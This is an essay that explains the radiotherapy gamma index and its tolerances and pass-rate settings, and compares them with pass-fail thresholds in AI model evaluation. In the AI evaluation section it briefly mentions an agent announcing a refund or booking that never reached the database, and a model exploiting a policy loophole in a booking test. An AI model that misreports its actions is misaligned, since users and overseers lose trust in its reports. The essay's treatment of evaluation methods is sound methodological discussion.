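# Pass-fail tolerances in AI evaluation and the gamma index from radiotherapy

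## What is being compared, and what a tolerance does

The gamma index measures how closely two distributions of radiation dose agree. Medical physicists use it mostly before a cancer patient's first treatment, to compare the dose a machine delivers with the dose planned on a computer. At any point, the dose can be too high or too low, or the right dose can land in slightly the wrong place. The index divides each kind of error by the amount the clinic allows and combines the two into one number. Software then usually reports the percentage of points where that number is acceptable.

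Similarly, people who test AI models compare what a model does with what it should do, try to ignore harmless variation, and summarize thousands of comparisons as a percentage. Nobody appears to have published a gamma index for the behaviour of language models, so it is not obvious whether the idea would work there.

### The plan and the phantom

Physicists use the gamma index mainly in intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which a machine fires x-rays at a tumour from several directions and varies the intensity across each beam with a multileaf collimator. According to the American College of Radiology's *ACR–ARS Practice Parameter for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapy (IMRT)*, this device is essentially a metal block sliced into thin leaves, which a computer moves individually in and out of the beam. Radiation passes through the gap between opposing leaves, and a sequence of differently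 shaped gaps builds up the dose patch by patch.

A treatment plan contains the instructions for the machine and the dose those instructions should produce. A radiation oncologist outlines the tumour and the organs to spare, and the planning team enters dose limits for each. Planning software searches for beam angles and intensities that meet the limits. In a typical head and neck case, the main tumour gets 70 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) over 35 sessions, while lymph regions at lower risk get 63 or 56 gray over the same sessions.

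A computer stores the planned dose as a long list of locations and the dose at each one, which physicists call a dose distribution. A measured distribution has the same form. *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch and colleagues, 2018), a report for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, gives the example of a film 20 cm square, which yields 160,000 points when scanned at half-millimetre spacing.

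Physicists cannot fill a patient with detectors, so they measure the dose in a phantom, a block or cylinder, often plastic, that stands in for the body and holds film or an array of detectors. They recompute the plan's dose for the phantom, deliver the beams to it, and compare the measured dose with the calculated dose. The reference distribution is the standard, normally the calculated dose. The software searches the evaluated distribution, normally the measured dose, for agreement with the reference. Physicists sometimes have to swap the two roles for mathematical reasons.

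There are many possible errors to catch: leaves miss their positions, the beam's output drifts, and the planning software models the ends of the leaves imperfectly. In older forms of radiotherapy, a leaf error of 1 or 2 mm may be acceptable because it affects only the edge of the field. The American College of Radiology warns that IMRT needs accuracy better than a millimetre, because the leaves travel across the tumour and their errors change the dose inside it. Patients typically come in five days a week for five to eight weeks, according to the patient guide *Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy (IMRT)*, so a fault in the plan file can repeat dozens of times. *Safety considerations for IMRT* (Moran, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), which cites newspaper reports of serious radiotherapy accidents, recommends doing the check before the first treatment and again after any change to the treatment.

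A pass does not rule out every error. The phantom is uniform inside, so the test does not measure how well the software handles bone or lung. It also cannot detect a patient lying in the wrong position. If the oncologist outlined the wrong tissue, the plan can still pass because the machine delivers it accurately.

### Why one kind of difference is not enough

The obvious way to compare two lists of numbers is to subtract them. At a location $r$, the dose difference is

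$$\delta(r) = D_e(r) - D_r(r)$$

where $D_e$ is the evaluated dose and $D_r$ the reference dose. This works well where the dose is nearly uniform, as it usually is in the middle of a tumour. It works badly at the edge of a beam. Suppose the dose there falls by 10% of its maximum with every millimetre, and the whole measured pattern sits 1 mm to the left of the plan. Subtraction then gives an error of about 10% all along that edge, more than three times a common allowance of 3%. Yet a 1 mm shift may well be smaller than the uncertainty in how the patient lies on the table. Miften and colleagues reproduce a real case in which a film and a calculation looked much alike but differed by up to 15%, with the large differences all on steep edges.

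The alternative is to measure the distance-to-agreement, which is the distance from a reference point to the nearest place where the evaluated distribution has the same dose. On the steep edge this gives a sensible 1 mm, but in flat regions it is misleading. If the dose changes by only 0.1% per millimetre and the measurement runs 1% high throughout, the nearest matching dose is 10 mm away, so a trivial dose error looks like a gross misplacement. Where the dose is perfectly flat, there may be no matching dose nearby. Since most of a typical distribution is fairly flat, distance alone is of little use to physicists.

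Both failures follow from the same arithmetic. If the dose changes by $g$ percent per millimetre, a shift of $s$ millimetres appears as a dose difference of roughly $g \times s$ percent, and a dose error of $e$ percent appears as a distance of roughly $e/g$ millimetres.

| | Steep edge (10% per mm) | Flat region (0.1% per mm) |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 mm shift, expressed as a dose difference | 10% | 0.1% |
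| A 1% dose error, expressed as a distance | 0.1 mm | 10 mm |

On the steep edge, a true dose error of 10% and a harmless shift of 1 mm produce the same discrepancy at a single point. No calculation on that point alone can distinguish them, so any rule that accepts the shift also accepts the dose error.

A point tolerance sets the largest dose difference and the largest distance the physicist will accept at one point. The notation 3%/2 mm means 3% in dose and 2 mm in distance. The gamma index is the smallest combined separation in dose and distance between a reference point and the evaluated distribution, measured in units of those tolerances. The point passes if its gamma index is 1 or less.

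Ideally the tolerance would depend on the tissue. Miften and colleagues suggest that a dose tolerance of 3% might suit a tumour and 10% some muscle, and that a distance tolerance of 2 mm might suit the edge of the spinal cord and 5 mm or more might suit muscle. But a phantom has no spinal cord, and the dose pattern inside it does not line up with the patient's organs. So clinics generally use one pair of numbers for the whole distribution, knowing that a given deviation matters far more in some places than in others.

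### The same steps in an AI evaluation

An evaluation of a language model starts with a test case, which is an input plus a criterion for success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines one in which a frustrated customer wants a refund from a customer-support agent, meaning a language model that can operate software tools. The agent's output includes both the messages it writes and the changes it makes to the company's records. These can disagree, as when an agent announces a booking or a refund that never reached the database.

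A grader then scores the output. In the refund example, ordinary code checks that the refund went through, that it did not exceed 100, and that the agent verified the customer's identity. A second language model grades the rest using a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria, such as whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

A threshold then turns the scores into a verdict on the test case. The evaluator can require every grader to pass, or can require a weighted total of the scores to reach some value. With a weighted total, a warm tone can make up for a missing identity check if the weights allow it.

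The evaluator then combines the results, usually into the share of test cases that pass. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often give it several attempts at each case and have to decide how to count them. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding every time. The higher figure might be the relevant one for a coding tool whose user can discard bad attempts, but the lower figure is plainly the relevant one for an agent that issues refunds.

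In the last step, a developer decides whether to release the new version, hold it back or send it for repair. Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% on suites of tasks a model already handles, so that any drop signals a fault. Buyers also use results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, mentions decisions about procurement and implementation.

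A test case corresponds roughly to a point in the dose distribution, and the grader to the dose comparison. Nothing in the pipeline yet corresponds to the gamma index's distance tolerance, which is set in millimetres.

### Three kinds of reference

A radiotherapy plan specifies a numerical dose at every point. AI evaluators compare models against several kinds of reference, only some of which provide a number at every point.

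The simplest reference for grading a model's answer is an answer key. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes question-and-answer tests with set answers in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). These tests often measure knowledge retrieval. A program can grade them by matching text, but strict matching fails a correct answer in unexpected wording, much as subtracting one dose map from another fails a correct dose that is 1 mm out of place. The key can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the one the test's designers had in mind.

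The outputs of a reference model are another possible standard. Companies sometimes serve a quantised copy of a model, which stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision and so costs less to run. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites audits showing that providers may do this without telling customers. An auditor can send the same prompts to the original and the copy and compare the answers. This is the closest AI equivalent of the phantom measurement, and has the same limitation: a faithful copy of a badly behaved model will pass. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that evaluators may struggle to detect a degraded copy from aggregate results alone.

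A model can also be compared with a specification, a written statement of how it should behave. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow the specifications they publish. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present a test suite for OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the document is partly a target and that the company does not claim its models already follow it perfectly.

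A specification contains no reference output from which to subtract the model's output, so a person or a model has to read it and judge whether the output adheres to it. In their own audit, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write prompts to test each statement in a developer's specification, and kept 20 per statement. They sent these to the model under test, and a judge model marked each response true or false for adherence. The overall score was the average of those marks.

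A statement in OpenAI's specification said that in cases of imminent physical harm, a model should offer a disclaimer and generic safety advice, without being prescriptive. Judge models marked several responses as violations because they gave instructions for CPR. The researchers thought the responses were in the spirit of the statement and blamed its wording. A low score against a specification can therefore mean that the model misbehaved, that the judge read the statement too literally, or that the statement was badly worded.

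Radiotherapy also has something like a specification, the oncologist's list of dose limits. Planning software converts those limits into a dose at every point before a physicist runs the comparison, so the gamma index doesn't use the list itself. A specification for a language model has not been converted in this way, and it isn't clear that it could be.

### Two thresholds that are easy to confuse

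*Clinical Workflow of Spine Stereotactic Radiotherapy and Radiosurgery* (2026) describes one hospital's rule. Physicists there compare each plan with a phantom measurement at 2%/2 mm, leave out the low-dose regions, and pass the plan if at least 90% of the remaining points meet the criterion. The 2%/2 mm point tolerance limits how far off any one point may be, while the 90% pass-rate limit restricts how many points may exceed that tolerance.

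A pass rate and a point tolerance mean little without each other. A delivery with a 95% pass rate at a loose point tolerance may be worse than one with 90% at a strict tolerance. The two are easy to confuse because physicists also use the term "tolerance limit", which in gamma analysis is a limit on the pass rate. If the pass rate falls below the tolerance limit, they investigate, since the process may have left its normal range. If it falls below a second figure, the action limit, they do not accept the result without further justification. The same confusion can arise in AI evaluation. "The model meets a 90% standard" could mean that every answer earned 90% of the rubric's marks, or that 90% of answers earned full marks and the rest were very poor.

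The limit on the pass rate doesn't depend on where the failing points are or how badly they fail. On the 20 cm film, if every point is counted, a 90% limit allows 16,000 points to fail. If those points were all in one place, they would cover a square more than 6 cm on a side, which is large enough to contain many tumours. Miften and colleagues also note that a tumour can be such a small part of the irradiated volume that treating it incorrectly barely changes the pass rate.

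An average over test cases can do the same. In the audit by Ahmed and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed its developer's specification in 79% of cases on average. That average doesn't show that the model scored lower on some important statements, including one on avoiding political manipulation.

A single number that combines two kinds of deviation can conceal failures that matter, and this can happen at either threshold. A deviation that should fail, such as the 10% dose error that looks like a 1 mm shift, may fall within the point tolerance. Or the point may fail but barely lower the pass rate, because thousands of other points passed.

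## How the gamma index combines dose difference and distance

Dose difference suits flat regions and distance-to-agreement suits steep edges. Miften and colleagues trace the idea of using each test where it works to a 1993 proposal by Van Dyk and colleagues, who wanted physicists to judge steep regions by distance. But an IMRT beam can contain every slope from flat to steep, and Cutanda Henríquez and Vargas Castrillón (2011), in *A Probability Approach to the Study on Uncertainty Effects on Gamma Index*, point out that there is no reasonable rule for choosing between the two tests at a point inside such a beam.

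### The composite test

In *A software tool for the quantitative evaluation of 3D dose calculation algorithms*, Harms, Low and colleagues (1998) applied both the dose-difference and distance tests at every point. A point passes their composite test if it meets either tolerance. With tolerances of 3% and 3 mm, a 1% dose error in a flat region passes on dose difference, and a 1 mm shift on a steep edge passes on distance.

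The pass-fail verdict doesn't measure how far a point is outside the tolerances, so a point that barely exceeds both gets the same result as one that exceeds both tenfold. The software could display the dose difference at the failing points, but where the dose changes steeply, a small position error produces a large dose difference.

### The gamma index

Low, Harms and colleagues (1998), in *A technique for the quantitative evaluation of dose distributions*, replaced the separate tests for dose difference and distance with one measurement. On a graph with position on the horizontal axis and dose on the vertical axis, the reference point is a dot and the evaluated distribution is a curve. The gamma index is the length of the shortest line from the dot to the curve. If the two agree perfectly, the curve runs through the dot and the index is zero.

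A slanted line on this graph has no length at first, because one axis is in millimetres and the other in percent. Dividing each axis by its tolerance fixes this. A displacement of 1.5 mm is half of a 3 mm tolerance, and a dose difference of 1.5% is half of a 3% tolerance, so both become the plain number 0.5. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the separation between the reference point and any candidate point on the evaluated curve:

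$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{\Delta d^2} + \frac{\delta^2}{\Delta D^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the distance between the two points, $\delta$ is the difference between their doses, $\Delta d$ is the distance tolerance and $\Delta D$ is the dose tolerance. In this formula $\delta$ compares doses at two different places, whereas the ordinary dose difference compares them at the same place. The software works out $\Gamma$ for all the candidates and keeps the smallest value:

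$$\gamma = \min \Gamma$$

The reference point passes if $\gamma \le 1$.

Suppose the evaluated dose is 10% too high at the reference point and falls by 10% per millimetre to the right. At 3%/3 mm, the search to the right goes like this:

| Distance from the reference point | Remaining dose difference | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 10% | 3.33 |
| 0.5 mm | 5% | 1.67 |
| 0.9 mm | 1% | 0.45 |
| 0.99 mm | 0.1% | 0.33 |
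| 1.5 mm | −5% | 1.74 |

The smallest value is 0.33, so the point passes comfortably.

The positions on the graph where $\Gamma$ equals 1 form an ellipse around the reference dot, reaching $\Delta D$ above and below it and $\Delta d$ to either side. The reference point passes if the evaluated distribution touches or enters the ellipse. A film has two spatial dimensions as well as dose, so the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. Low and colleagues centred their ellipsoids on measured points and searched the calculated dose, so in their paper the measurement is the reference.

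The composite test can be drawn on the same graph as a plus sign. The vertical bar covers dose differences of up to $\Delta D$ at the reference position, and the horizontal bar covers positions within $\Delta d$ at the reference dose. A point passes the composite test if the curve crosses either bar. Since the ellipse encloses the whole plus sign, a curve that crosses either bar also enters the ellipse, so every point that passes the composite test also passes the gamma test.

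Gamma also passes some points that the composite test fails. Suppose the dose at a point is 4% too high and falls by 1% per millimetre. The nearest matching dose is 4 mm away, so the point fails both the 3% and the 3 mm tolerance. But 2 mm away the dose is only 2% too high, and the combined separation there is 0.94, which is below 1, so the point passes gamma. This example is an exception to Cutanda Henríquez and Vargas Castrillón's statement that a point that exceeds both tolerances fails the gamma test. In practice the difference seems small. Miften and colleagues report that the two tests mostly agree on clinical dose distributions, with gamma slightly less strict.

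The gamma index measures disagreement on a scale. At 3%/3 mm, a gamma index of 1.01 can mean a dose difference of 3.03% in a flat region, which few physicists would worry about, while a gamma index of 3 means a serious disagreement. Bak, Choi and colleagues (2012) criticize this scale in *Modified dose difference method for comparing dose distributions*. A gamma index of 2 is not as easy to understand as a dose difference of 3%. The index also has no sign, so it does not show whether the dose was too high or too low.

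### How the slope changes the permitted error

The search in the table followed a straight line, and for a straight line the answer has a simple formula. Let the evaluated dose be wrong by $\delta$ at the reference point and change by $g$ percent per millimetre. After moving a distance $x$ in the direction that brings the doses together, the remaining dose difference is $\delta - gx$, so

$$\Gamma^2 = \frac{x^2}{\Delta d^2} + \frac{(\delta - gx)^2}{\Delta D^2}$$

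Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives the position of the closest candidate:

$$x = \frac{g\,\Delta d^2\,\delta}{\Delta D^2 + g^2 \Delta d^2}$$

Putting this back into the first equation gives

$$\gamma = \frac{|\delta|}{\sqrt{\Delta D^2 + g^2 \Delta d^2}}$$

Where the dose is flat, $g$ is zero and gamma is the dose difference divided by its tolerance. On a very steep edge, the $\Delta D^2$ term hardly matters and gamma is close to $|\delta|/(g\,\Delta d)$, which is the distance-to-agreement divided by its tolerance. *Evaluation of the gamma dose distribution comparison method* (Low and Dempsey, 2003) describes the same two limits. The index therefore moves between the two tests automatically, so nobody has to decide which regions count as steep.

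With a dose tolerance of 3%, a dose error of 10% in a flat region gives a gamma of 3.33, and the point fails badly. Where the dose changes by 10% per millimetre, the same error gives a gamma of 0.33 if the distance tolerance is 3 mm. Tightening the distance tolerance to 1 mm raises gamma to 0.96, and the point still passes.

Rearranging the formula gives the largest dose error that can pass, $\sqrt{\Delta D^2 + g^2 \Delta d^2}$, which grows with the slope:

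| Slope | Largest passing error at 3%/3 mm | Largest passing error at 3%/1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3% | 3% |
| 1% per mm | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 5% per mm | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 10% per mm | 30.1% | 10.4% |

So the "3%" in 3%/3 mm limits the dose error only where the dose is flat. Cutanda Henríquez and Vargas Castrillón also write that the two tolerances are no longer strict under gamma.

This leniency makes room for a 3 mm shift, which changes the dose by 30% on the steepest slope in the table, but it lets through a true dose error of 30% as well. How much this matters depends on where else the error appears. If the machine's output is 10% too high everywhere, the flat regions will fail even though the edges pass. If a fault affects only the steep regions, there may be no flat region in which to catch it. (In a language model, a steep slope would be a place where a small change in wording causes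 a large change in behaviour.)

### Three errors at the edge of a beam

Low and colleagues tested the index on the edge of an x-ray beam, using smooth curves with known errors and a point tolerance of 3%/3 mm.

| Error | Maximum γ |
|---|---|
| 2.5 mm shift | 0.83 |
| 2.5 mm shift and 2.5% normalisation error (every dose multiplied by a slightly wrong factor) | 1.14 |
| 2.5 mm shift and 2.5% dose offset (the same amount added to every dose) | 1.18 |

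The first result is 2.5 mm divided by 3 mm. In the other two cases, neither error exceeds its own tolerance, but some points fail because the index combines the two errors.

The straight-line formula shows which points these are. When the shift and the offset both raise the dose, the total dose error on a slope of $g$ is $2.5g + 2.5$ percent, and

$$\gamma = \frac{2.5g + 2.5}{\sqrt{9 + 9g^2}}$$

Gamma peaks at 1.18, where the slope is 1% per millimetre. It is 0.83 in a flat region and 0.91 on a slope of 10% per millimetre. Points fail only where the slope is between about 0.2% and 4.3% per millimetre, at the shoulders of the edge, where the dose starts to fall or levels off. The steepest part passes, although the dose there is more than 25% wrong. The normalisation error shrinks with the dose, so the maximum is probably slightly below 1.18.

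Software can make errors even on these simple curves, partly because it has to estimate the dose between stored points. Hariri Tabrizi, Heidarloo and Tavallaie (2020), in *Introduction of a Reliable Software for the Calculation of the Gamma Index*, ran all three examples through three programs. For the shift with the dose offset, one program's pass rate was 31 percentage points below the rate they read off the published graph.

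### The exchange rate between dose and distance

Dividing by the tolerances also sets the weight of distance relative to dose. A displacement of 1 mm counts as much as a dose error of 1% at 3%/3 mm, and as much as 1.5% at 3%/2 mm. Low and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the two tolerances are equally significant, so at 3%/3 mm, a dose error of exactly 3% has to be as bad as a displacement of exactly 3 mm. This is a clinical judgement, and the mathematics provides no evidence for it.

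The ellipse is also a choice, and Low and colleagues suggested that other shapes could replace it. The shape matters most on moderate slopes. With a slope of 1% per millimetre and a tolerance of 3%/3 mm, the ellipse allows a dose error of up to 4.2%. A rectangle, which would accept any candidate within both 3% and 3 mm, would allow 6%, and a diamond drawn between the tips of the plus sign would allow 3%. On a straight slope, the diamond would pass and fail the same points as the composite test and also give a number.

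They also suggested letting the tolerances vary from place to place. Baran and colleagues (2020) did this for distance in *Statistical approach to the selection of the tolerances for distance to agreement*. They used 22 plans, simulated 100 deliveries with ordinary random errors, and measured how much the distance-to-agreement varied at each point. In a sample plan, the standard deviation of that distance averaged about 3 mm, but it differed greatly across the plan and was smaller on steep slopes. They therefore tightened the distance tolerance on those slopes, which made the test more sensitive to shifts. The tighter tolerance also limits the growth in permitted dose error, because $\Delta d$ shrinks where $g$ is large.

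In *A note on the interpretation of the gamma evaluation index*, Ceberg (2013) proposed replacing both tolerances with the standard deviations of the uncertainties in dose and position. In simulated tests, the squared gamma values then followed a chi-squared distribution, the standard distribution for sums of squared random errors. The exchange rate between dose and distance then depends on how precisely physicists can measure each one. This makes the rate easier to defend, but leaves it with little connection to what would harm the patient.

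Low and colleagues also suggested reporting the angle of the shortest line, since a line close to the dose axis indicates a disagreement in dose and a line close to the distance axis indicates one in position. However, the angle mostly shows how steep the dose is at that point. For a straight slope, the tangent of the angle from the dose axis is $g\,\Delta d/\Delta D$, which does not depend on the error. At 3%/3 mm and a slope of 10% per millimetre, the line lies 84 degrees from the dose axis whether the cause was a 1 mm shift or a true dose error of 10%.

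### The search runs in one direction

Graves, Jia and Jiang (2012) note in *Effect of Statistical Fluctuation in Monte Carlo Based Photon Beam Dose Calculation* that swapping the reference and evaluated distributions can change the gamma index. The effect can be large. Suppose a plan calls for a flat dose, and the machine delivers it correctly except in a strip 4 mm wide, where the dose is 30% too high. If the plan is the reference, every point under the strip is within 2 mm of a correct dose. At 3%/3 mm no gamma index exceeds 0.67, so every point passes. The result would be the same if the dose in the strip were ten times too high.

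If the physicist makes the measurement the reference, the software starts from a point in the strip and searches the flat plan for a similar dose. It finds none, and gamma is 10. *The delta envelope* (Blanpain and Mercier, 2009) explains that, in general, gamma can miss large deviations in the evaluated distribution because the search does not have to use all of that distribution's points.

Random noise has a similar effect. Because the search keeps the best match it finds, noise in the evaluated distribution creates extra chances of a good match. Graves and colleagues tested this on a prostate plan and a head and neck plan, using simulated doses with adjustable statistical noise. More noise in the evaluated dose raised the pass rate, while more noise in the reference lowered it. A noisier measurement can therefore raise a plan's pass rate if the measurement is used as the evaluated distribution.

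### Other ways to compare doses

Some of the alternatives to gamma exist partly because the search used to be slow. In 2003 Low and Dempsey reported a typical time of five minutes for a single film. Bakai and colleagues removed the search altogether in the same year with a measure called χ (chi). The software documentation page *rt chi index* gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

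$$\chi = \frac{D_e - D_r}{\sqrt{\Delta D^2 + g_r^2 \Delta d^2}}$$

where $g_r$ is the slope of the reference dose at that point. This is the straight-line formula for gamma with two changes. The sign survives, so χ distinguishes too much dose from too little, and the slope comes from the reference instead of the evaluated distribution. The second change matters for the 4 mm strip. The plan is flat there, so χ is 10 and the points fail.

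According to Miften and colleagues, Bakai and colleagues found that χ and gamma gave essentially the same results. The two can differ where the slope changes. Suppose a point lies in a flat region, 1 mm from an edge where the dose starts to fall by 10% per millimetre. If the whole edge moves 2 mm inward, the dose at that point drops by 10%. There is still almost the full dose 1 mm away, so gamma is 0.33 and the point passes. The slope of the reference is zero at the point itself, so χ is −3.33 and the point fails, although the shift was within the 3 mm tolerance.

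Blanpain and Mercier fixed this by drawing the gamma ellipsoid around every reference point and taking the highest and lowest doses that the ellipsoids reach at each location. These limits form a band of permitted doses that allows for nearby edges. The software can then check a measurement with little more than subtraction. Computing the band took them eight seconds for a grid of about three million points, whereas a fast gamma calculation on a grid of that size took up to two minutes.

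Gradient compensation, by Moran and colleagues, is simpler. The physicist chooses a distance to allow for uncertainty in position, and the software multiplies it by the local dose gradient to get the allowed dose difference. The physicist then examines any difference beyond that, in units of dose.

The normalised agreement test builds some clinical judgement into the score. Childress introduced it, along with a summary figure called the NAT index, in *The design and evaluation of a two-dimensional dose verification system*. Like the composite test, it scores a point zero, meaning no error, if the point meets either tolerance. It also ignores any point that received less than the calculated dose if that calculated dose was under 75% of the maximum, assuming that the point lies outside the tumour and a low dose does no harm. For each remaining point, the software divides the dose difference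 and the distance by their tolerances, takes the smaller ratio, subtracts 1 and weights the result by the dose at that point. The NAT index is the average score.

This treats an underdosed tumour as worse than underdosed muscle, which gamma with a single pair of tolerances cannot do. But the 75% rule can miss some underdosing. In the head and neck case described earlier, the tumour gets 70 gray and some lymph regions get 56. If a hot spot raised the maximum to 75 gray, the cut-off would be 56.25 gray, and the test would ignore underdosing in those lymph regions.

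Bak and colleagues proposed another measure, which divides the dose difference by a factor that grows with the slope and gives a result in units of dose. They set its pass mark by experiment to match gamma, and the two methods gave the same evaluation in about 87% of the cases at their hospital. Results for individual plans could still differ widely. Among nine plans they tabulated, one had 25% of its points fail gamma and 13% fail the new measure, while another had 0.4% and 11%. Bak and colleagues say the pass-fail results become very sensitive when many points lie close to the pass mark.

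## How analysis settings change the pass rate

Besides setting the point tolerance, a physicist who runs a gamma analysis has to choose which points to count, what "3%" is a percentage of, how finely to search between stored points, and which distribution is the reference. Each choice can change the pass rate even if the plan and the measurement stay the same.

### Points that are easy to pass

Miften and colleagues built a test case from simple mathematical shapes. The dose is 200 centigray (cGy, hundredths of a gray) in the middle of a round field, falls by 5% per millimetre around that, and is a constant 8 cGy beyond the slope. They changed the slope or the dose levels to make an evaluated distribution, then calculated benchmark pass rates with two inclusion thresholds. The software leaves points with doses below the inclusion threshold out of the pass rate.

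| Point tolerance | Pass rate, 4% threshold | Pass rate, 5.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3%/3 mm | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 2%/3 mm | 93.4% | 75.3% |
| 3%/2 mm | 90.2% | 63.1% |
| 2%/2 mm | 88.3% | 55.4% |

The surround gets 4% of the maximum dose, so the lower threshold includes it and the higher one excludes it. The beam is the same in both columns. All four rows are consistent with a surround that makes up nearly three quarters of the points and never fails. Out of every 1,000 points, about 730 would be in the surround and 270 in the beam. At 3%/3 mm, 49 of these points fail, all of them in the beam. That is 4.9% of all the points but 18% of those in the beam.

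The surround is easy to pass because of how small its dose is. If the 3% tolerance is a percentage of the maximum, it allows an error of 6 cGy everywhere. A surround point that should get 8 cGy then passes with anything from 2 to 14. (Easy test cases can raise the pass rate of an AI evaluation in the same way.)

The pass rate changes sharply between 4% and 5.5% only because the surround has a single dose. Real plans contain a range of low doses, so the effect is more gradual. Song, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Gamma analysis dependence on specified low‐dose thresholds for VMAT QA*, analysed 30 plans with thresholds from 0% to 15% of the maximum. For the ten prostate plans, raising the threshold from 0% to 15% lowered the average pass rate from 99.7% to 99.6% at 3%/3 mm, from 97.6% to 95.1% at 2%/2 mm, and from 79.2% to 64.9% at 1%/1 mm. The researchers had already excluded points outside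 the radiation field, which made the effect smaller.

A high threshold also has a drawback. If the maximum dose is 70 gray, a 10% threshold excludes every point below 7 gray. Song and colleagues cite reports of second cancers in regions that received low doses, especially in children.

In the benchmark figures, the distance tolerance also affects the pass rate more than the dose tolerance does. With the surround excluded, tightening the dose tolerance from 3% to 2% lowers the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points, while tightening the distance tolerance from 3 mm to 2 mm lowers it by 18.8. The straight-line formula for gamma explains most of this difference. On a slope of 5% per millimetre, the largest dose error that can pass is 15.3% at 3%/3 mm, 15.1% at 2%/3 mm and 10.4% at 3%/2 mm. *Evaluation of a Quantitative Dose Comparison Tool for IMRT and Conformal Therapy* describes a similar result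 for a square field shifted sideways, where halving the distance tolerance had more effect than halving the dose tolerance.

### What the percentage refers to

Global normalisation expresses every dose difference as a percentage of one common dose, often the maximum, while local normalisation uses the dose at the point itself. In the middle of a tumour, the two methods give nearly the same percentage. At a point that gets a fifth of the maximum, a global tolerance of 3% allows an error of 15% of the local dose, five times what a local tolerance of 3% allows.

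Bailey and colleagues compared the two on 79 head and neck fields and 25 prostate fields, with an inclusion threshold of 10%. Miften and colleagues give their pass rates:

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck, 3%/3 mm | 93.5% | 70.6% |
| Head and neck, 2%/2 mm | 77.9% | 50.5% |
| Prostate, 3%/3 mm | 96.7% | 90.8% |
| Prostate, 2%/2 mm | 80.4% | 66.3% |

Switching from global to local normalisation at 3%/3 mm lowers the pass rate for the head and neck fields by 23 percentage points, a larger drop than from tightening the criteria to 2%/2 mm under global normalisation. For the prostate fields, the switch lowers the pass rate by only 6 points, so there is no fixed conversion between global and local pass rates.

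Raising the inclusion threshold also has opposite effects under global and local normalisation. It excludes low-dose points, which are the easiest to pass under global normalisation and the hardest under local. In the brain plans that Song and colleagues analysed at 2%/2 mm, raising the threshold from 0% to 10% lowered the global pass rate from 98.5% to 97.0% but raised the local one from 77.1% to 94.5%. A physicist who raises the threshold to make the test stricter will therefore make it more lenient under local normalisation.

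Miften and colleagues prefer global normalisation for routine checks because local normalisation requires unrealistic accuracy where the dose is low. They reserve local normalisation for commissioning and troubleshooting. However, global normalisation can hide errors in regions where the dose is low but still matters.

Physicists also use "normalise" for a different operation. In relative-dose mode, the software rescales the dose distributions so that they agree at a chosen point, then compares their shapes. This removes any error that multiplies every dose by the same factor. It also makes the result depend heavily on the chosen point. If the measurement there is 3% low, the rescaling raises every other measured dose by about 3%.

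Miften and colleagues show how much the pass rate for a single field can depend on where the doses are matched. When the software matched them on the central axis of the beam, 221 of 300 points passed, or 73.7%. When it matched them at the point of maximum dose, the pass rate was 92.4%. Matching them at a third location, 25 mm from the axis in each direction, gave 263 passes out of 266, or 98.9%. The program had picked that location because it produced a high pass rate. The number of points compared also changed, presumably because rescaling moved some of them across the inclusion threshold.

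### Searching between stored points

The gamma index is a minimum over a continuous dose distribution, but a computer stores doses only at separate points. If the software tests only those points, it can miss the closest match and report a gamma that is too high.

Suppose two dose distributions are identical, with a slope of 10% per millimetre, but the stored points of the evaluated distribution lie halfway between those of the reference. The true gamma is zero. If the points are 3 mm apart, the nearest evaluated point is 1.5 mm away and its dose differs by 15%, so at 3%/3 mm the software calculates a gamma of 5.0. If the software interpolates, estimating the doses between stored points, it finds the match and the error disappears.

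Miften and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the spacing of the evaluated distribution be no more than a third of the distance tolerance, or 1 mm for a 3 mm tolerance, with interpolation if necessary. Their reasoning assumes that the search finds a point with the right dose and that the only error is in the distance to it. That assumption can fail where the dose changes very steeply. In the example above, two identical distributions still have a gamma of 1.7 at a spacing of 1 mm, which falls to 0.4 at 0.25 mm. The square-field study also needed interpolation to 0.25 mm.

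Analysis settings can change the pass rate substantially on realistic data. FREDtools' *Gamma Index Validation Report* (2026) compares three programs on one proton field. The reference was the planned dose, and the evaluated distribution was a Monte Carlo recalculation, which estimates dose by simulating many random particle paths. At 2%/2 mm with global normalisation, the pass rate was 87.9% with FREDtools, 87.7% with PyMedPhys, and 55.3% with plastimatch on its default setting.

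By default, plastimatch tested only stored points, which were 2.5 mm apart. With a tolerance of 2 mm, the distance term for even the nearest neighbouring point was 2.5/2 = 1.25, above the passing limit of 1, so no neighbouring point could produce a pass. The gamma test in effect became a plain dose-difference test. When the developers turned on interpolation and used a 1 mm grid, plastimatch's pass rate came within one percentage point of FREDtools'.

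The number of dimensions searched also affects the pass rate. A two-dimensional search looks for a match within one slice of the dose distribution, while a three-dimensional search also looks in the slices above and below. The extra candidates can lower the minimum but cannot raise it, so the pass rate can rise without any improvement in the treatment. Pulliam and colleagues compared the two searches on 50 plans, and Miften and colleagues report that up to 2.9% more points passed in three dimensions. Al Sa'd, Graham and colleagues also found that more points passed with the three-dimensional search.

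### Noise and the choice of reference

The 4 mm strip of excess dose described earlier passes or fails depending on which distribution the software searches. That choice also determines how random noise affects the result.

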